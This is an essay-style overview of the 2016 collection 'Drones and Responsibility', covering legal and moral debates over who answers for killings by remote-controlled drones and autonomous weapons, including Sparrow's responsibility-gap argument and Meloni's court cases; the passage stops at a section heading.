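# "Drones and Responsibility" (2016): Who Answers for Killing by Remote and Autonomous Weapons

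## The book, its contributors and its basic terms

Di Nucci and Santoni de Sio's *Drones and Responsibility* (2016) is a collection of essays by lawyers, philosophers and engineers on who should answer when a drone or an autonomous weapon kills someone wrongly. A drone is an unmanned vehicle that a human operator controls from a distance, and in this literature it is usually an armed aircraft. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. A drone operator may be thousands of kilometres from the person killed but still decides to fire. Because nobody makes that decision with an autonomous weapon, several contributors ask whether anyone can fairly be blamed.

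Both editors are philosophers. When the book came out, Ezio Di Nucci was associate professor of medical ethics at the University of Copenhagen and worked mainly on ethics and the philosophy of action. Filippo Santoni de Sio taught the philosophy and ethics of technology at Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands. Routledge published the volume, a little over two hundred pages long, in July 2016.

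Most of the papers began at a workshop that the two editors organised in Delft on 28 and 29 March 2014. In the announcement, RoboLaw's *ROBOWAR Responsibility* (2014), the organisers asked what makes a weapon system an autonomous agent, how new weapons might put humans "out-of-the-loop", and what follows for moral and legal responsibility. They also asked how designers could avoid responsibility gaps, cases in which a machine causes a wrongful harm and it would be unfair to hold any person responsible. The poster, Delft University of Technology's *robowar responsibility workshop* (2014), lists speakers who wrote eight of the book's eleven chapters.

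### The eleven chapters

Santoni de Sio and Di Nucci open *Drones and Responsibility* with a thirteen-page introduction, "Mapping the Field". Its abstract begins with the philosopher Robert Sparrow's argument that a commanding officer cannot be responsible for everything an autonomous machine does, because orders do not determine the machine's actions. It then covers court cases over targeted killings by the United States and Israel, and the duties of engineers. The chapters follow in four parts.

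Part I is about legal responsibility. Dan Saxon asks which individuals could face criminal charges for what an autonomous drone does. Saxon had worked as a senior prosecutor at the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, according to the author's note to the later book *Fighting Machines*. Chantal Meloni asks who is legally responsible for targeted killings by drone. According to the Nuhanovic Foundation's summary of Meloni's *State and Individual Responsibility for Targeted Killings by Drones* (2016), states tend to conceal their part in such operations and refuse to let judges review them. This creates an accountability vacuum, in which the people responsible never have to answer for their actions.

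Part II turns to states. Müller (2016), in *Autonomous Killer Robots Are Probably Good News*, argues that states should not ban autonomous weapons. The chapter draws on joint work with Tom Simpson, an Oxford philosopher who spoke at the Delft workshop but has no chapter in the book. Bernhard Koch, of the Institut für Theologie und Frieden in Germany, asks what remote killing does to moral integrity, in *Moral Integrity and Remote-Controlled Killing* (2016). (Several library catalogues have "Moral Identity" instead.) Koch had already written on the subject for a military ethics journal, in *Of Men and Machines* (2014). Its summary gives many reasons for regarding targeted killing as immoral, but also ethical reasons in favour of combat drones, among them the wish to protect one's own soldiers. Jesse Kirkpatrick asks what a state owes to the members of its forces who operate drones.

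Part III covers design and the interaction between people and machines. Asa Kasher adapts Alan Turing's imitation game to ask where the threshold for drones that kill should lie. In Turing's game, a machine passes if an interrogator cannot tell its answers from a person's. Tjerk de Greef asks how humans can delegate tasks to intelligent systems without losing track of responsibility. Aimee van Wynsberghe and Michael Nagenborg ask how design might "civilize" drones.

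Part IV deals with moral responsibility. Alex Leveringhaus asks how far automated targeting should change the way we blame military personnel for breaking the laws of war. Michael Funk, Bernhard Irrgang and Silvio Leuteritz treat combat drones as part of information warfare and make three moral claims about responsibility for them. Finally, *Autonomous Killer Drones* (Mukerji, 2016) considers whether drones should ever make life-and-death decisions and, according to its abstract, concludes that they should not.

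The sharpest contrast in the collection is between Müller and Mukerji. Both reject Sparrow's argument against killer robots, but Müller would let armies use the weapons and Mukerji would not. The subtitle, "Perspectives on Remotely Controlled Weapons", fits the contents loosely, because Müller, Mukerji and Saxon are all concerned with machines that would choose targets for themselves.

### From remote control to autonomy

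The Reaper, an armed US Air Force aircraft, is a drone in the ordinary sense. A pilot flies it over a satellite link while a second crew member works the sensors. The aircraft may hold its course by autopilot, but humans decide on each strike. Di Nucci (2017), in *Drones and the Threshold for Waging War*, points out that such operators can live at home with their families and fly deadly missions during working hours.

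Taranis, a British prototype of a jet-propelled combat drone, automates more of the work. According to a United Nations report that Müller cites, it can search for, identify and locate enemies by itself, may engage a target only when mission command authorises the attack, and can defend itself against enemy aircraft. A human remains "in the loop", as the field calls it, because attacks on located targets need approval. However, that human is judging a target that the machine has already found and classified, and may have little other information.

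The Phalanx gun goes further, although it is by far the oldest of these systems. Navies have used radar-guided guns of this type to defend ships since the 1970s. Current versions identify and attack incoming missiles, rockets, artillery fire, aircraft and surface vessels according to criteria the operator has set. The main reason for leaving the human out is speed. Müller mentions a comparable German system for protecting tanks that reacts in under 400 milliseconds, far too fast for anyone to approve each shot. The commander decides beforehand whether to set the gun to "weapons free", and by Müller's account does so only when it is nearly certain that fast, missile-like objects are hostile.

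The most advanced aircraft, Taranis, is therefore not the most autonomous weapon. It can handle a far more open task than Phalanx, which guards one ship against a short list of threats, but Phalanx fires without human approval. Müller concludes that autonomy is a matter of degree and is always relative to something. Phalanx has autonomy over which incoming object it shoots, but no autonomy over when it is activated. Müller also imagines a bird-sized drone that could find one particular person, perhaps by a mobile phone signal, then pursue and kill them "like a 'hit man'". Such a drone would combine the open search of Taranis with the unsupervised firing of Phalanx, the combination that worries most critics of autonomous weapons.

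Müller argues that the vagueness of autonomy is a problem for anyone who wants a ban, since it would be very hard to write criteria for which systems count. This objection has some force, because the usual definition, a weapon that selects and attacks targets without further intervention, already covers Phalanx. Campaigners must therefore either exempt defensive guns or oppose equipment that navies have relied on for decades. But it is not hard to imagine an exemption for weapons that fire only at incoming munitions, and Müller accepts that states have successfully banned other classes of weapon, such as anti-personnel mines.

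Müller finds the word "drone" too narrow, because it leaves out ships and ground vehicles, and too broad, because the drones then in service were remote-controlled. Remote-controlled and autonomous weapons also differ in how far their use can be scaled up. *Is there a right to use military force below the threshold of war?*, a 2024 article from a German military ethics journal, describes autonomous weapons as an advance on remote-controlled ones that is likewise meant for precise, small-scale effects. But armies can also deploy autonomous weapons in swarms, and the article counts a swarm as a means of mass destruction. A force of Reapers cannot grow in that way because each has its own crew.

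### Legal and moral terms

International humanitarian law governs conduct in armed conflict. The contributors rely mainly on two of its principles. Distinction is the duty to attack only combatants and military objects. Proportionality is the duty not to cause civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the expected military advantage. An attack can satisfy distinction and still violate proportionality. For example, an ammunition store is a legitimate target, but a commander who expects the attack to kill the families in the next street may not bomb it for a trivial military gain.

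Whether a machine could respect these duties depends heavily on the setting. Müller thought it fairly feasible to build weapons that recognise tanks or submarines, but expected it to remain very difficult for some time to build ones that can tell an individual combatant from a civilian. Müller would leave judgements of proportionality to the commander, who could confine the weapon to a stretch of ocean where only the enemy's navy is likely to be. This works only because the commander has picked a place without civilians. In a town, where people constantly move in and out of danger, a judgement made before launch may be out of date when the weapon fires.

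Heyns, Akande and colleagues explain in written evidence to the UK Parliament that a drone strike is lawful only if it satisfies humanitarian law, human rights law and the law on the use of force between states. The state may be responsible for an unlawful strike, and in certain circumstances individuals may also bear criminal responsibility. A responsible state may owe reparation to another state or to victims, whereas an individual may be put on trial. Saxon's 2016 dissertation, *Autonomous Weapon Systems, Human Dignity and International Law*, describes the aim of international criminal law as prohibiting serious violations and holding the people who take part in them criminally responsible.

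Command responsibility is a commander's criminal liability for failing to prevent or punish crimes by subordinates, as distinct from liability for ordering those crimes. The prosecution must show, roughly, that the commander had effective control over the subordinates, knew or should have known of their crimes, and did not take reasonable steps to stop or punish them. The doctrine was developed for human subordinates, who can commit crimes and be punished, so it is unclear whether it applies to machines.

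Backward-looking responsibility means being open to blame, punishment or a demand for explanation for something that has happened. Forward-looking responsibility is a duty to see that something goes well in future, such as an engineer's duty to design safely. In the abstract of their introduction, Santoni de Sio and Di Nucci connect forward-looking responsibility with value-sensitive design, an approach that turns moral values into technical requirements while engineers are still designing a system. They write that ethical reflection under this approach should focus mainly on the forward-looking duties of engineers and designers. An engineer who neglects a forward-looking duty to test a targeting system becomes open to blame when it fails, and it would be hard to say what the blame was for without that duty.

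### The policy debate of 2012 to 2014

The book was written soon after the dispute over autonomous weapons reached governments. In November 2012 Human Rights Watch called for a pre-emptive ban on fully autonomous weapons. That same month the US Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons. The directive requires that commanders and operators be able to apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when a weapon uses force, and that officials review any proposal to use autonomy in a novel way before formal development begins. Müller describes American policy as a moratorium on systems without a human in the loop that the government could lift at any time. Even that may overstate the restriction, since "appropriate" judgement need not include approval of each attack and a review can end in permission.

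Christof Heyns, then the UN Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions, called for an international moratorium on autonomous weapons in 2013. In a passage that Müller quotes, Heyns nonetheless found it foreseeable that these weapons could comply with the law under certain circumstances, especially alongside human soldiers. Müller objects that a rapporteur on unlawful executions was the wrong person to raise the matter, because whether a killing is extrajudicial does not depend on the weapon used. This seems right as a point of law, but it leaves out the possibility that some weapons make such killings easier to order. Di Nucci later argued that drones had done this by making military action more politically acceptable.

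In February 2014, a month before the Delft workshop, the European Parliament passed a resolution on armed drones that also called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons. It condemned as violations of international law any drone strikes made outside a declared war on another state's territory without that state's consent or the approval of the UN Security Council. The first UN meeting of experts on autonomous weapons took place in Geneva that May under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular types of arms. Delegates discussed meaningful human control, the principle that humans must keep control of decisions to use lethal force and so remain responsible for them.

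Opinion was already divided along the same lines before the book appeared. In *Kontroversen der Militärethik & Sicherheitskultur* (Arkin, Goose and colleagues, 2014), Stephen Goose of Human Rights Watch argued for a preventive ban on autonomous weapons, and the roboticist Ronald Arkin, a leading defender of research on such systems, wrote about autonomous weapons and civilian casualties. Koch's article on men and machines appeared in the same issue. In Britain, a policy commission at the University of Birmingham recommended a ban in October 2014, partly because it could not see who would be responsible for unlawful attacks.

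Since the book was published, the Pentagon has issued a revised directive, in 2023, and the Geneva talks have moved from informal discussion to working on the text of possible rules. Armed drones have also spread well beyond the few states the contributors had in mind. Rogers (2024), in *De Gruyter Handbook of Drone Warfare*, counts at least 113 countries and 65 non-state actors with access to them.

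## Responsibility when a human operator kills from a distance

A Reaper's crew carry out its missile attacks, usually with a superior's approval. Sparrow's worry that nobody's orders determine what an autonomous weapon does therefore hardly arises here. Even so, many such killings have led to no trial and very little public explanation. Chantal Meloni's chapter discusses the reasons.

### State and individual liability

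According to the abstract of Meloni's chapter, drone missiles do not differ from the other weapons that armed forces ordinarily use. The Nuhanovic Foundation summarizes Meloni as arguing that targeted killings violate the right to life, so the state is responsible and individuals may be criminally liable. That claim is too broad, because the law of armed conflict lets one side kill an enemy commander by surprise. It is much more plausible for killings outside armed conflict, where human rights law permits lethal force only as a last resort against an imminent threat to life.

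State responsibility and individual criminal liability require different proof. A state is responsible for breaches of international law by its forces and agencies, whichever of their members committed them. A criminal conviction requires a case against a particular person, and for most war crimes the prosecution must prove that the person acted with intent or knowledge. A pilot who knowingly fires at a civilian commits a war crime, as does the officer who ordered it. A crew that honestly mistakes a farmer for a fighter usually does not, although the state may still have broken its duty to take precautions before attacking.

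*The International Law Framework Regulating the Use of Armed Drones* (2016), by Heyns and three other lawyers, explains why a strike abroad needs more justification than self-defence or the consent of the country concerned, which governments often cite. Self-defence can justify using force on another state's territory, but it does not excuse a breach of humanitarian or human rights law during the operation. Consent does not excuse one either, because the right to life belongs to the individual and no government can waive it on that person's behalf. Pakistan, Yemen and Somalia all consented to American strikes at some point, though Pakistan later withdrew its consent. The article cites reports that US drones killed at least 2,300 people in Pakistan between 2004 and 2014, including 420 identified civilians.

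In principle, then, the families of people killed unlawfully by drones have claims against a state, and prosecutors may have suspects. The accountability vacuum appears when families try to pursue those claims or prosecutors try to pursue those suspects.

### Meloni's cases

Anwar Al-Aulaqi was an American preacher in Yemen whom the US government regarded as a leader of al-Qaeda's branch there. In 2010, after the press reported that Al-Aulaqi was on a kill list, his father asked a federal court in Washington to forbid the killing. The judge dismissed the case, holding that the father had no standing to sue on his son's behalf and that the decision to target Al-Aulaqi was a political question for the other branches. A drone strike killed Al-Aulaqi in September 2011. Two weeks later another strike killed his sixteen-year-old son. The family then sued senior officials for damages. In 2014 a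 second judge rejected the argument that courts could not review the killing of a citizen, but still dismissed the suit because the law gave the family no right to damages in such a case.

The plaintiffs had little trouble identifying whom to sue, and the defendants in the second case included a former defence secretary and a former director of the CIA. But courts dismissed the first suit before the strike and the second after it, so no court ever examined the evidence against Al-Aulaqi. Meloni finds such dismissals troubling because they mean that a federal court cannot hear a complaint about a violation of an American citizen's right to life. Foreigners, who make up nearly all the dead, have an even weaker position in American courts.

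According to the abstract of Di Nucci and Santoni de Sio's introduction, Meloni discusses this case alongside the killing of Salah Shehadeh to show how hard it is to establish legal responsibility in domestic courts. In July 2002 an Israeli fighter jet dropped a one-tonne bomb on the house in Gaza where Shehadeh, the leader of Hamas's military wing, was staying. The blast killed him and more than a dozen civilians, many of them children. The weapon was not a drone, which fits Meloni's point that the method makes no legal difference. Israeli campaigners petitioned the Supreme Court for a criminal investigation, and the government eventually appointed a commission of inquiry. In 2011 the commission reported that the harm to civilians had been disproportionate, attributed this to faulty intelligence and found no grounds for prosecution.

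Israel investigated the killing and published its conclusions, which is more than the Al-Aulaqi family obtained. The investigation's weakness was that two of the three commissioners came from the army and the security service. A state that investigates itself in this way may clear its officials because they were blameless or because it prefers not to prosecute them. An independent criminal investigation could have established which was the case.

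Meloni also sees some progress. The CIA and the Department of Defense asked for approval to put another American, Mohanad Mahmoud Al Farekh, on the kill list. The Department of Justice refused, citing his right to be presumed innocent. According to the summary, the publicity around Al-Aulaqi influenced its decision. Al Farekh instead stood trial in New York, where a jury convicted him in 2017. Meloni takes this as evidence that litigation can change policy even when the plaintiffs lose. That is plausible, though other factors may have mattered too, including Pakistan's ability to arrest him. The killing was prevented because officials had to justify it to other officials beforehand, so the case is not an example of anyone answering for a death.

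In the remaining case, a US drone strike in Pakistan in 2015 mistakenly killed two hostages held by al-Qaeda, the American Warren Weinstein and the Italian Giovanni Lo Porto. President Obama apologised in public, promised an independent review and raised the question of compensating the families. No American president had done this for a drone strike before. The state did accept responsibility, but only because the president was willing to. Relatives of Pakistani civilians killed in drone strikes received no comparable apology and had no court in which to demand one.

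German courts have since dealt with a related claim by two Yemenis who lost relatives in an American strike in 2012. They sued Germany because the United States relays signals for its drones through the Ramstein air base. On 15 July 2025 the Federal Constitutional Court rejected their complaint. It held that Germany can have a duty to protect people abroad if the case has a sufficient connection with German state authority and there is a serious danger of systematic violations of international law. It did not find such a danger here. This supports Meloni only in part, because the judges heard the case and left room for a stronger claim. But the officials who ordered the strike were not before the court and did not have to explain it.

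### Does distance itself make a difference?

Meloni's view of the drone as just another weapon seems incomplete in one respect. Enemark (2023), in *Moralities of Drone Violence*, discusses the American strike that killed the Iranian general Qasem Soleimani and nine other people near Baghdad airport in January 2020. The operators killed them without leaving the United States and without any immediate risk that foreign authorities would capture and question them. Agents who kill on foreign soil do run that risk. After French agents sank the *Rainbow Warrior* in Auckland in 1985, killing a photographer, New Zealand's police caught two of them and a court sent them to prison. With a drone, the state where the attack happens has nobody to arrest, so accountability depends more on the state that ordered it.

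American officials gave shifting reasons for killing Soleimani, describing it as a defence against attacks he was planning and also as justice for past ones. Agnès Callamard, who had succeeded Heyns as UN Special Rapporteur, concluded that human rights law applied and that the United States had arbitrarily violated Soleimani's right to life. Special rapporteurs cannot compel anyone to act on their findings.

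The problem has also spread beyond the countries Meloni discusses. At least 19 states had conducted drone strikes by 2023, according to JURIST's *AI-Enabled Drones, State Responsibility, and the Rule of Law* (2025). Callamard and Horn, in *Drones*, describe how the practice spread from a few Western powers, whose adherence to international law was doubtful, to other states and to armed groups in several regions. Meloni's hopeful examples relied on a free press and a justice department able to refuse the CIA, and many of the newer users have neither.

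### The accountability vacuum and the responsibility gap

Suppose a missile destroys a minibus and kills a family travelling to a funeral. The bus carried no fighters. In one version, a Reaper crew fired the missile after the commander ignored an analyst's warning that there were children on board. The government will neither confirm nor deny the strike, and the courts dismiss the relatives' suit on grounds of national security. Somebody is plainly to blame, and a government file probably contains the name. This is an accountability vacuum, and a court with the power to order disclosure could end it.

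In the other version, an autonomous drone chose the minibus. The government publishes all its records, which show that engineers had tested the system thoroughly, that the commander had used it within its approved limits, and that the software misclassified the bus for reasons nobody could reasonably have foreseen. If Sparrow is right, the records would then confirm a responsibility gap, because there would be no one the relatives could fairly blame, however much they learned.

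Even then, the relatives might have a claim against the state, whose responsibility does not depend on finding an individual culprit. The responsibility gap, if there is one, concerns individuals, and it needs a different remedy from the relatives' lack of access to a court. Better records might help with the gap if they revealed a negligent engineer, but they would not help relatives who cannot get a judge to read them. *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026), from DKI APCSS, a US defence institute in Hawaii, distinguishes traceability, the ability to reconstruct how a system reached its output, from accountability, which requires a human being who must answer for the consequences. Müller expects digital records to make responsibility easier to assign, but tracing how a system reached its output does not ensure that anyone answers for the result.

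A vacuum and a gap can also occur together. A government might keep the records of the autonomous drone secret and announce that it had malfunctioned in a way nobody could predict. Outsiders could not tell whether this was true. A vacuum usually has to end before anyone can establish that there is a gap, which is a good reason to take Meloni's problem first. Her problem is also better documented.

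### What states and operators owe

According to the abstract of Kirkpatrick's chapter, a state and its citizens have three duties towards drone operators: to recognise the work as a form of combat with its own demands and risks, to give operators what Kirkpatrick calls narrow support, and to make policy as transparent as is reasonably practicable. Transparency is meant to ensure that the state uses operators and operations only when necessary, proportionately and in a just cause. This adds a second reason to object to the secrecy that Meloni criticises. An operator who kills on the basis of a secret list has to trust that the list is right, so the secrecy that prevents relatives from succeeding in court may also leave the operator unable to tell whether the killing was justified.

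One of the risks Kirkpatrick has in mind is moral injury, the lasting distress of having done, or failed to prevent, something that violates one's own moral convictions. Enemark discusses this risk in *Drones Risk and Moral Injury*, which opens by quoting Brandon Bryant, a former US Air Force sensor operator, who said, "I was never prepared to take a life." Enemark argues that the danger, if real, undermines the case for sending drones in place of troops, because that case rests on sparing soldiers from harm. It does weaken the case, but a government could reply that it still prefers a distressed operator to a dead infantryman. Answering that reply would require knowing how common and how severe moral injury is among operators.

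In a separate article, Kirkpatrick also argued that operators can show courage, because it takes courage to face psychological and moral risks as well as bodily ones. Sparrow, in *Martial and moral courage in teleoperated warfare*, agrees that Kirkpatrick usefully draws attention to these risks, but distinguishes moral courage from martial courage. The distinction seems right insofar as an operator who refuses an unlawful order needs courage without being in physical danger. Moral courage is also the kind most relevant to responsibility.

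In the 2014 article, Koch asks whether soldiers should be allowed to shift all risk away from themselves, given that society asks them to be professional risk-takers. Koch also doubts that drones always make soldiers safer. If remote warfare is easier to accept politically, governments may use force more often and so expose more soldiers to danger, though Koch says the actual transfer of risk needs much more empirical research. Koch's chapter in the book discusses the integrity of the person who kills, which its subtitle calls "a missing perspective".

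Olsthoorn, in *Integrity, Moral Courage and Innere Führung*, concludes that armed forces can do little with integrity as people usually understand it, because the idea is vague and depends too much on each person's own view. Someone can be entirely faithful to bad principles. Enemark offers a more definite standard in *Enhanced Ethics for Military Users of Armed Drones*, which separates strikes that protect troops or civilians under attack from strikes on individuals far from any fighting. Operators often take pride in the first kind, which an immediate need to save lives can justify. The second is harder to defend, and most of Meloni's cases are of this kind.

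Funk, Irrgang and Leuteritz connect combat drones with information warfare, and this connection also matters for judging operators. A crew controls the missile but depends on analysts, informants and sensors for nearly everything it knows about the person on the screen. If the intelligence is false and the crew had no reason to doubt it, most of the blame belongs to whoever supplied or approved it.

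### Operators at home and the threshold for war

In a 2017 article, Di Nucci discusses Koch's suspicion that remote warfare makes force more acceptable. The philosophers Zack Beauchamp and Julian Savulescu had argued that drones make war more likely by reducing casualties on the side that uses them, and that this is not always bad, because some wars are humanitarian interventions. They had in mind cases like Rwanda, where fear of losses helped keep the United States out. Di Nucci does not dispute that such interventions can be good, but objects that one must also count all the other violence that a lower threshold for using force permits. Much of that violence, Di Nucci adds, may not be war in the traditional sense, especially targeted killing.

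Di Nucci then questions the causal claim. Drones may both reduce military casualties and make war more likely without the first causing the second. When Obama defended drone strikes in 2013, he warned that conventional operations would make Americans look like an occupying army. Drones are also harder for the media to report on. If these are the real reasons for using drones, they could lower the threshold for war even while increasing deaths on the side that uses them, for example by provoking terrorism against its civilians. Di Nucci acknowledges having no evidence that this has happened. The argument shows only that Beauchamp and Savulescu have not ruled it out.

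Lastly, Di Nucci asks whether the operator's domestic life changes who may be attacked. If an enemy strikes an operator on the way to work and kills bystanders, have the bystanders become liable to attack because a combatant lives among them? Di Nucci leaves this open, but suggests that if operators are legitimate targets only while on duty, the technology has reduced their liability as well as the danger they face, because a traditional soldier may be attacked while resting at a base but an operator resting at home may not.

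Di Nucci's suggestion conflicts with the law on uniformed operators in a war between states. The enemy may generally attack members of the armed forces whether or not they are on duty, even at home in the suburbs. An attacker may not target their civilian neighbours and must weigh the neighbours' likely deaths under the rule of proportionality. Living among civilians may therefore protect operators in practice, but it puts those civilians at risk. The suggestion fits civilian employees of an intelligence agency better, since civilians generally lose their protection from attack only while they take a direct part in the fighting.

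## Whether autonomous weapons leave nobody responsible

In *Killer Robots* (2007), the philosopher Robert Sparrow imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have clearly shown that they want to surrender. The aircraft has reasons for the attack, but they do not justify it. A human pilot who did the same would face a war crimes charge. Sparrow concludes that when there is no pilot, a court could not fairly try anyone for the attack.

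Andreas Matthias had introduced the term "responsibility gap" three years earlier, for learning machines in general. Such machines improve by acting in the world and adjusting to the results, so they will inevitably make some mistakes in use, and neither their makers nor their users can foresee which ones. Matthias thought society must either give up these machines or accept that nobody will be responsible for some of the harm they do. Sparrow argued that it would be wrong for armies, at least, to accept this.

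### Sparrow's argument

Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, restate the argument before attacking it. Its steps are roughly these:

1. An army may fight only by means that leave someone responsible for wrongful killings.
2. Autonomous weapons will sometimes kill people wrongly.
3. The programmers are not responsible for those killings, because their task was to build a machine that learns and acts in ways nobody has scripted.
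4. The commander is not responsible, because the commander's orders do not determine what the machine attacks.
5. The machine is not responsible, because nobody can punish it.
6. Armies therefore may not use autonomous weapons.

Sparrow bases step 1 on respect for the people killed. He adapts this idea from Thomas Nagel, who held that anything we intentionally do to an enemy must be aimed at that enemy as a person. Step 4 relies on a comparison with human subordinates. An officer is responsible for the results of an order that soldiers obey, but not for what they do when they disobey it. On step 5, a machine that could suffer punishment would probably also be a full moral agent. Its life would then matter, so sending it to war in a soldier's place would bring no moral gain.

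Sparrow's argument applies only to machines with an intermediate degree of autonomy, which act for their own reasons but are not competent enough to take the blame. He compares them to child soldiers. The Phalanx gun is far below this level, and any weapon whose goals are fixed by its programmers probably is too. Simpson and Müller suggest that a machine reaches this level when it can choose its own goals. If so, a drone programmed to hunt tanks does not create the responsibility gap Sparrow describes, no matter how unpredictable its choice of tank is.

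### The decision to deploy

Most critics of the argument attack step 4. Simpson and Müller accept that nobody may be fully responsible when a child kills. In 1993 two ten-year-old boys abducted and murdered a toddler, James Bulger, in England. If the boys' parents could not have foreseen the murder, no one was fully responsible for it. But child soldiers are different, because adults have armed them. Joseph Kony, who led the Lord's Resistance Army in Uganda, and his adult lieutenants are responsible for the killings by the children he abducted. Their responsibility does not depend on Kony's evil purposes. Anyone who gives a dangerous tool to someone not competent to use it is negligent, even if the task itself is permissible. A general who deployed a machine that was not quite competent to choose targets would be negligent in the same way.

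Leveringhaus (2022) makes a similar point about risk in *Morally Repugnant Weaponry?*. A commander cannot know what an unpredictable weapon will do at a given moment, but knows it is likely to do something unforeseen and launches it anyway. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025) gives the example of a driver with epilepsy who has a seizure at the wheel and injures a cyclist. The driver had no control over the car then, but knew of the danger before setting out, so we would hold the driver responsible. On this view, a responsibility gap is possible only where the harm was unforeseeable, and the killing of civilians is a foreseeable result of using weapons.

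Johannes Himmelreich reaches a similar conclusion in *Responsibility for Killer Robots* (2019). He says the argument for a gap assumes that commanders have no control over whether autonomous weapons inflict harm. He rejects this assumption and holds that superiors can be morally responsible because they are in command.

These replies are convincing when a general deploys a poorly tested machine, but less so when the machine has proved more careful than human soldiers. A commander who sends well-trained troops into a town also knows that one of them may kill a civilian unlawfully, and we do not usually blame the commander for that killing. A commander who foresees a risk is answerable for the decision to take it, but if that decision was reasonable, it is hard to say what the commander did wrong. So a gap in responsibility may remain, though a smaller one than Sparrow described.

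### Müller on bridges and medicines

Müller's chapter accepts that such gaps will occur but disputes step 1. Suppose a bridge crosses a river that is usually two metres deep and has not risen above five metres in 200 years. An exceptional eight-metre flood then brings the bridge down and people die. If the engineers, inspectors and users all took due care, Müller says, nobody is responsible. Building every bridge to withstand such a flood would waste resources. Regulators likewise license drugs that they know will seriously harm a few patients. Society accepts these deaths, and Müller sees no reason to demand more of technology used in war. A weapon that often killed people with nobody responsible would be unacceptable, but rare cases do not justify a ban.

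Medicines are a better comparison for autonomous weapons than the bridge is. The bridge falls in conditions it was never meant to withstand, while a drone that mistakes a minibus for a troop carrier fails in ordinary conditions. By Müller's rule, someone is responsible when a system fails in conditions it should tolerate. But a drug can harm a patient in ordinary conditions even if it was made properly.

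Simpson and Müller discuss the malaria drug mefloquine, which makes some users hallucinate. If the acceptable rate is one patient in a thousand, it takes figures for many patients, not a single hallucination, to show whether the drug is good enough. Likewise, a single wrongful strike would not show whether a weapon was reliable enough to use. An army would need results from many realistic trials or attacks, and outsiders would need access to them.

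The joint article also corrects Müller's chapter, which describes cases in which nobody is responsible. Simpson and Müller say the drug company is responsible for the hallucinations, and may owe compensation, because it knowingly sells a product that can cause them. But it is not blameworthy if the drug meets the required standard. On this account, autonomous weapons leave a gap in blame, but the victims' families may still have a claim against somebody. This position is more defensible, and it answers part of Sparrow's worry about respect for the dead.

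Leveringhaus suggests another way to reject step 1. On one view of the ethics of killing, what matters is whether the target has become liable to attack, and the attacker's responsibility is irrelevant. This argument may work for enemy combatants, but it does not help with Sparrow's surrendering soldiers, who were not liable to attack.

### Records, regulation and consequences

Müller argues that autonomous weapons would make responsibility gaps rarer because they could store full records of what they did and of the instructions they received before a mission. Investigators of ordinary battles often lack reliable evidence. Müller also expects recording to prevent crimes, as it seems to do when police officers have to film themselves.

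However, as in the minibus case, records cannot identify a culprit where everybody took due care. They also do not end Meloni's accountability vacuum unless the state discloses them. Gaeta (2024) notes in *Who Acts When Autonomous Weapons Strike?* that judging whether an attack was lawful depends on sensitive military information that states do not release.

Müller proposes regulating autonomous weapons through technical standards and law. International technical standards would set how reliably a weapon must respect distinction and proportionality, and national authorities would enforce them. International humanitarian law and national criminal law would apply to people who broke the rules. Making or distributing a weapon below the standard would be a war crime. If a soldier used a weapon that met the standard in a situation it was not licensed for, the soldier would be responsible for any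 resulting crime. If everybody had taken due care, any deaths would count as accidents.

Whether to permit the weapons then depends on their overall consequences. In their favour, Müller says that robots do not rape or get angry or afraid, and can risk letting the enemy shoot first. They would spare soldiers and civilians death, injury and trauma. Against them, their limited judgement will lead to errors, and governments may fight more readily when fewer of their own troops will die. Müller replies that any weapon only one side has brings this last danger, which recedes once the other side catches up.

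Müller concludes that killer robots are good news provided they do not substantially increase the probability of war. The chapter gives no figures for the lives saved or the added risk of war. Müller admits that long-run consequences are very hard to judge, and that the results would certainly be bad if the weapons became cheap and easy to obtain.

That concession matters more now than in 2016. According to Gaeta, armies have used loitering munitions, which circle an area before diving onto a target, in many recent conflicts, and some types already rely on machine learning. A UN panel reported that one such drone, the Kargu-2, may have hunted down retreating soldiers in Libya without a data link to an operator. Loitering munitions are much easier to acquire than a Reaper or a Taranis.

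Mukerji rejects Sparrow's argument but still opposes the weapons. Leveringhaus thinks something is lost when no human can take pity on a target and hold fire, so the humanitarian benefits would have to be large to justify the weapons. He also considers it reckless to deploy weapons this unpredictable, with few exceptions, such as in extremely remote areas.

### Enemy civilians and fair risk

People who cross bridges or take medicines expect to benefit from them, and have usually accepted the risk. Enemy civilians have not agreed to face autonomous weapons, and the benefit goes to the other side, whose soldiers the weapons replace. Simpson and Müller compare these civilians to the Rats, Moles and Badgers in a version of *The Wind in the Willows* where only Toads own cars. These animals never drive but may still be run over, so it seems fair to blame someone, usually a Toad, for every accident.

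They answer this objection with the philosopher James Lenman's principle that anyone who imposes risks must take precautions for the sake of each person affected, and must be able to justify the result to each of them. Suppose 20 million people each face a 1 in 500,000 chance of dying, so we should expect 40 deaths. A government could halve everybody's risk, leaving 20 expected deaths. Or it could cut the risk to 1 in 19 million for 19 million people while raising it to 1 in 100,000 for the remaining million, leaving 11 expected deaths. The second option seems wrong despite the lower total, because it puts a million people in greater danger to protect the others.

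Autonomous weapons need not be like this, Simpson and Müller argue, because enemy civilians are already in danger from human troops. Call their risk of unjust death in a war fought by humans *r*₁ and their risk in a war fought partly by robots *r*₂. If *r*₂ is lower than *r*₁, the civilians gain too. The attacking side's soldiers gain more, since their risk disappears altogether, but it would be perverse to refuse civilians an improvement because others had received a larger one. The weapons must therefore meet two conditions:

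- They must put enemy civilians at less risk than an all-human force would (*r*₂ < *r*₁).
- That risk must be as low as is technologically feasible.

An army could not use weapons that failed the first condition even if they saved many of its own soldiers. This is a demanding standard, and a much better basis for regulation than the analogy with bridges.

However, the comparison assumes that the war would happen with or without robots. If a government would not have attacked without them, *r*₂ is certainly higher than the risk civilians would have faced in peacetime. Simpson and Müller acknowledge that the objection that robots could make war too easy is serious, and say that their conditions are necessary but not sufficient.

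They suggest that robots could patrol areas of Syria held by Islamic State and attack pickup trucks with heavy guns mounted on the back. Even if such robots killed fewer civilians than human troops would, they might put a farmer who carries a pump in the back of a pickup in more danger than before. The farmer could then make the same complaint as the unlucky million in Lenman's example. To satisfy Lenman's principle, the risk would have to fall for each identifiable group of civilians, not just on average, which is much harder to show.

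### What the criminal law can reach

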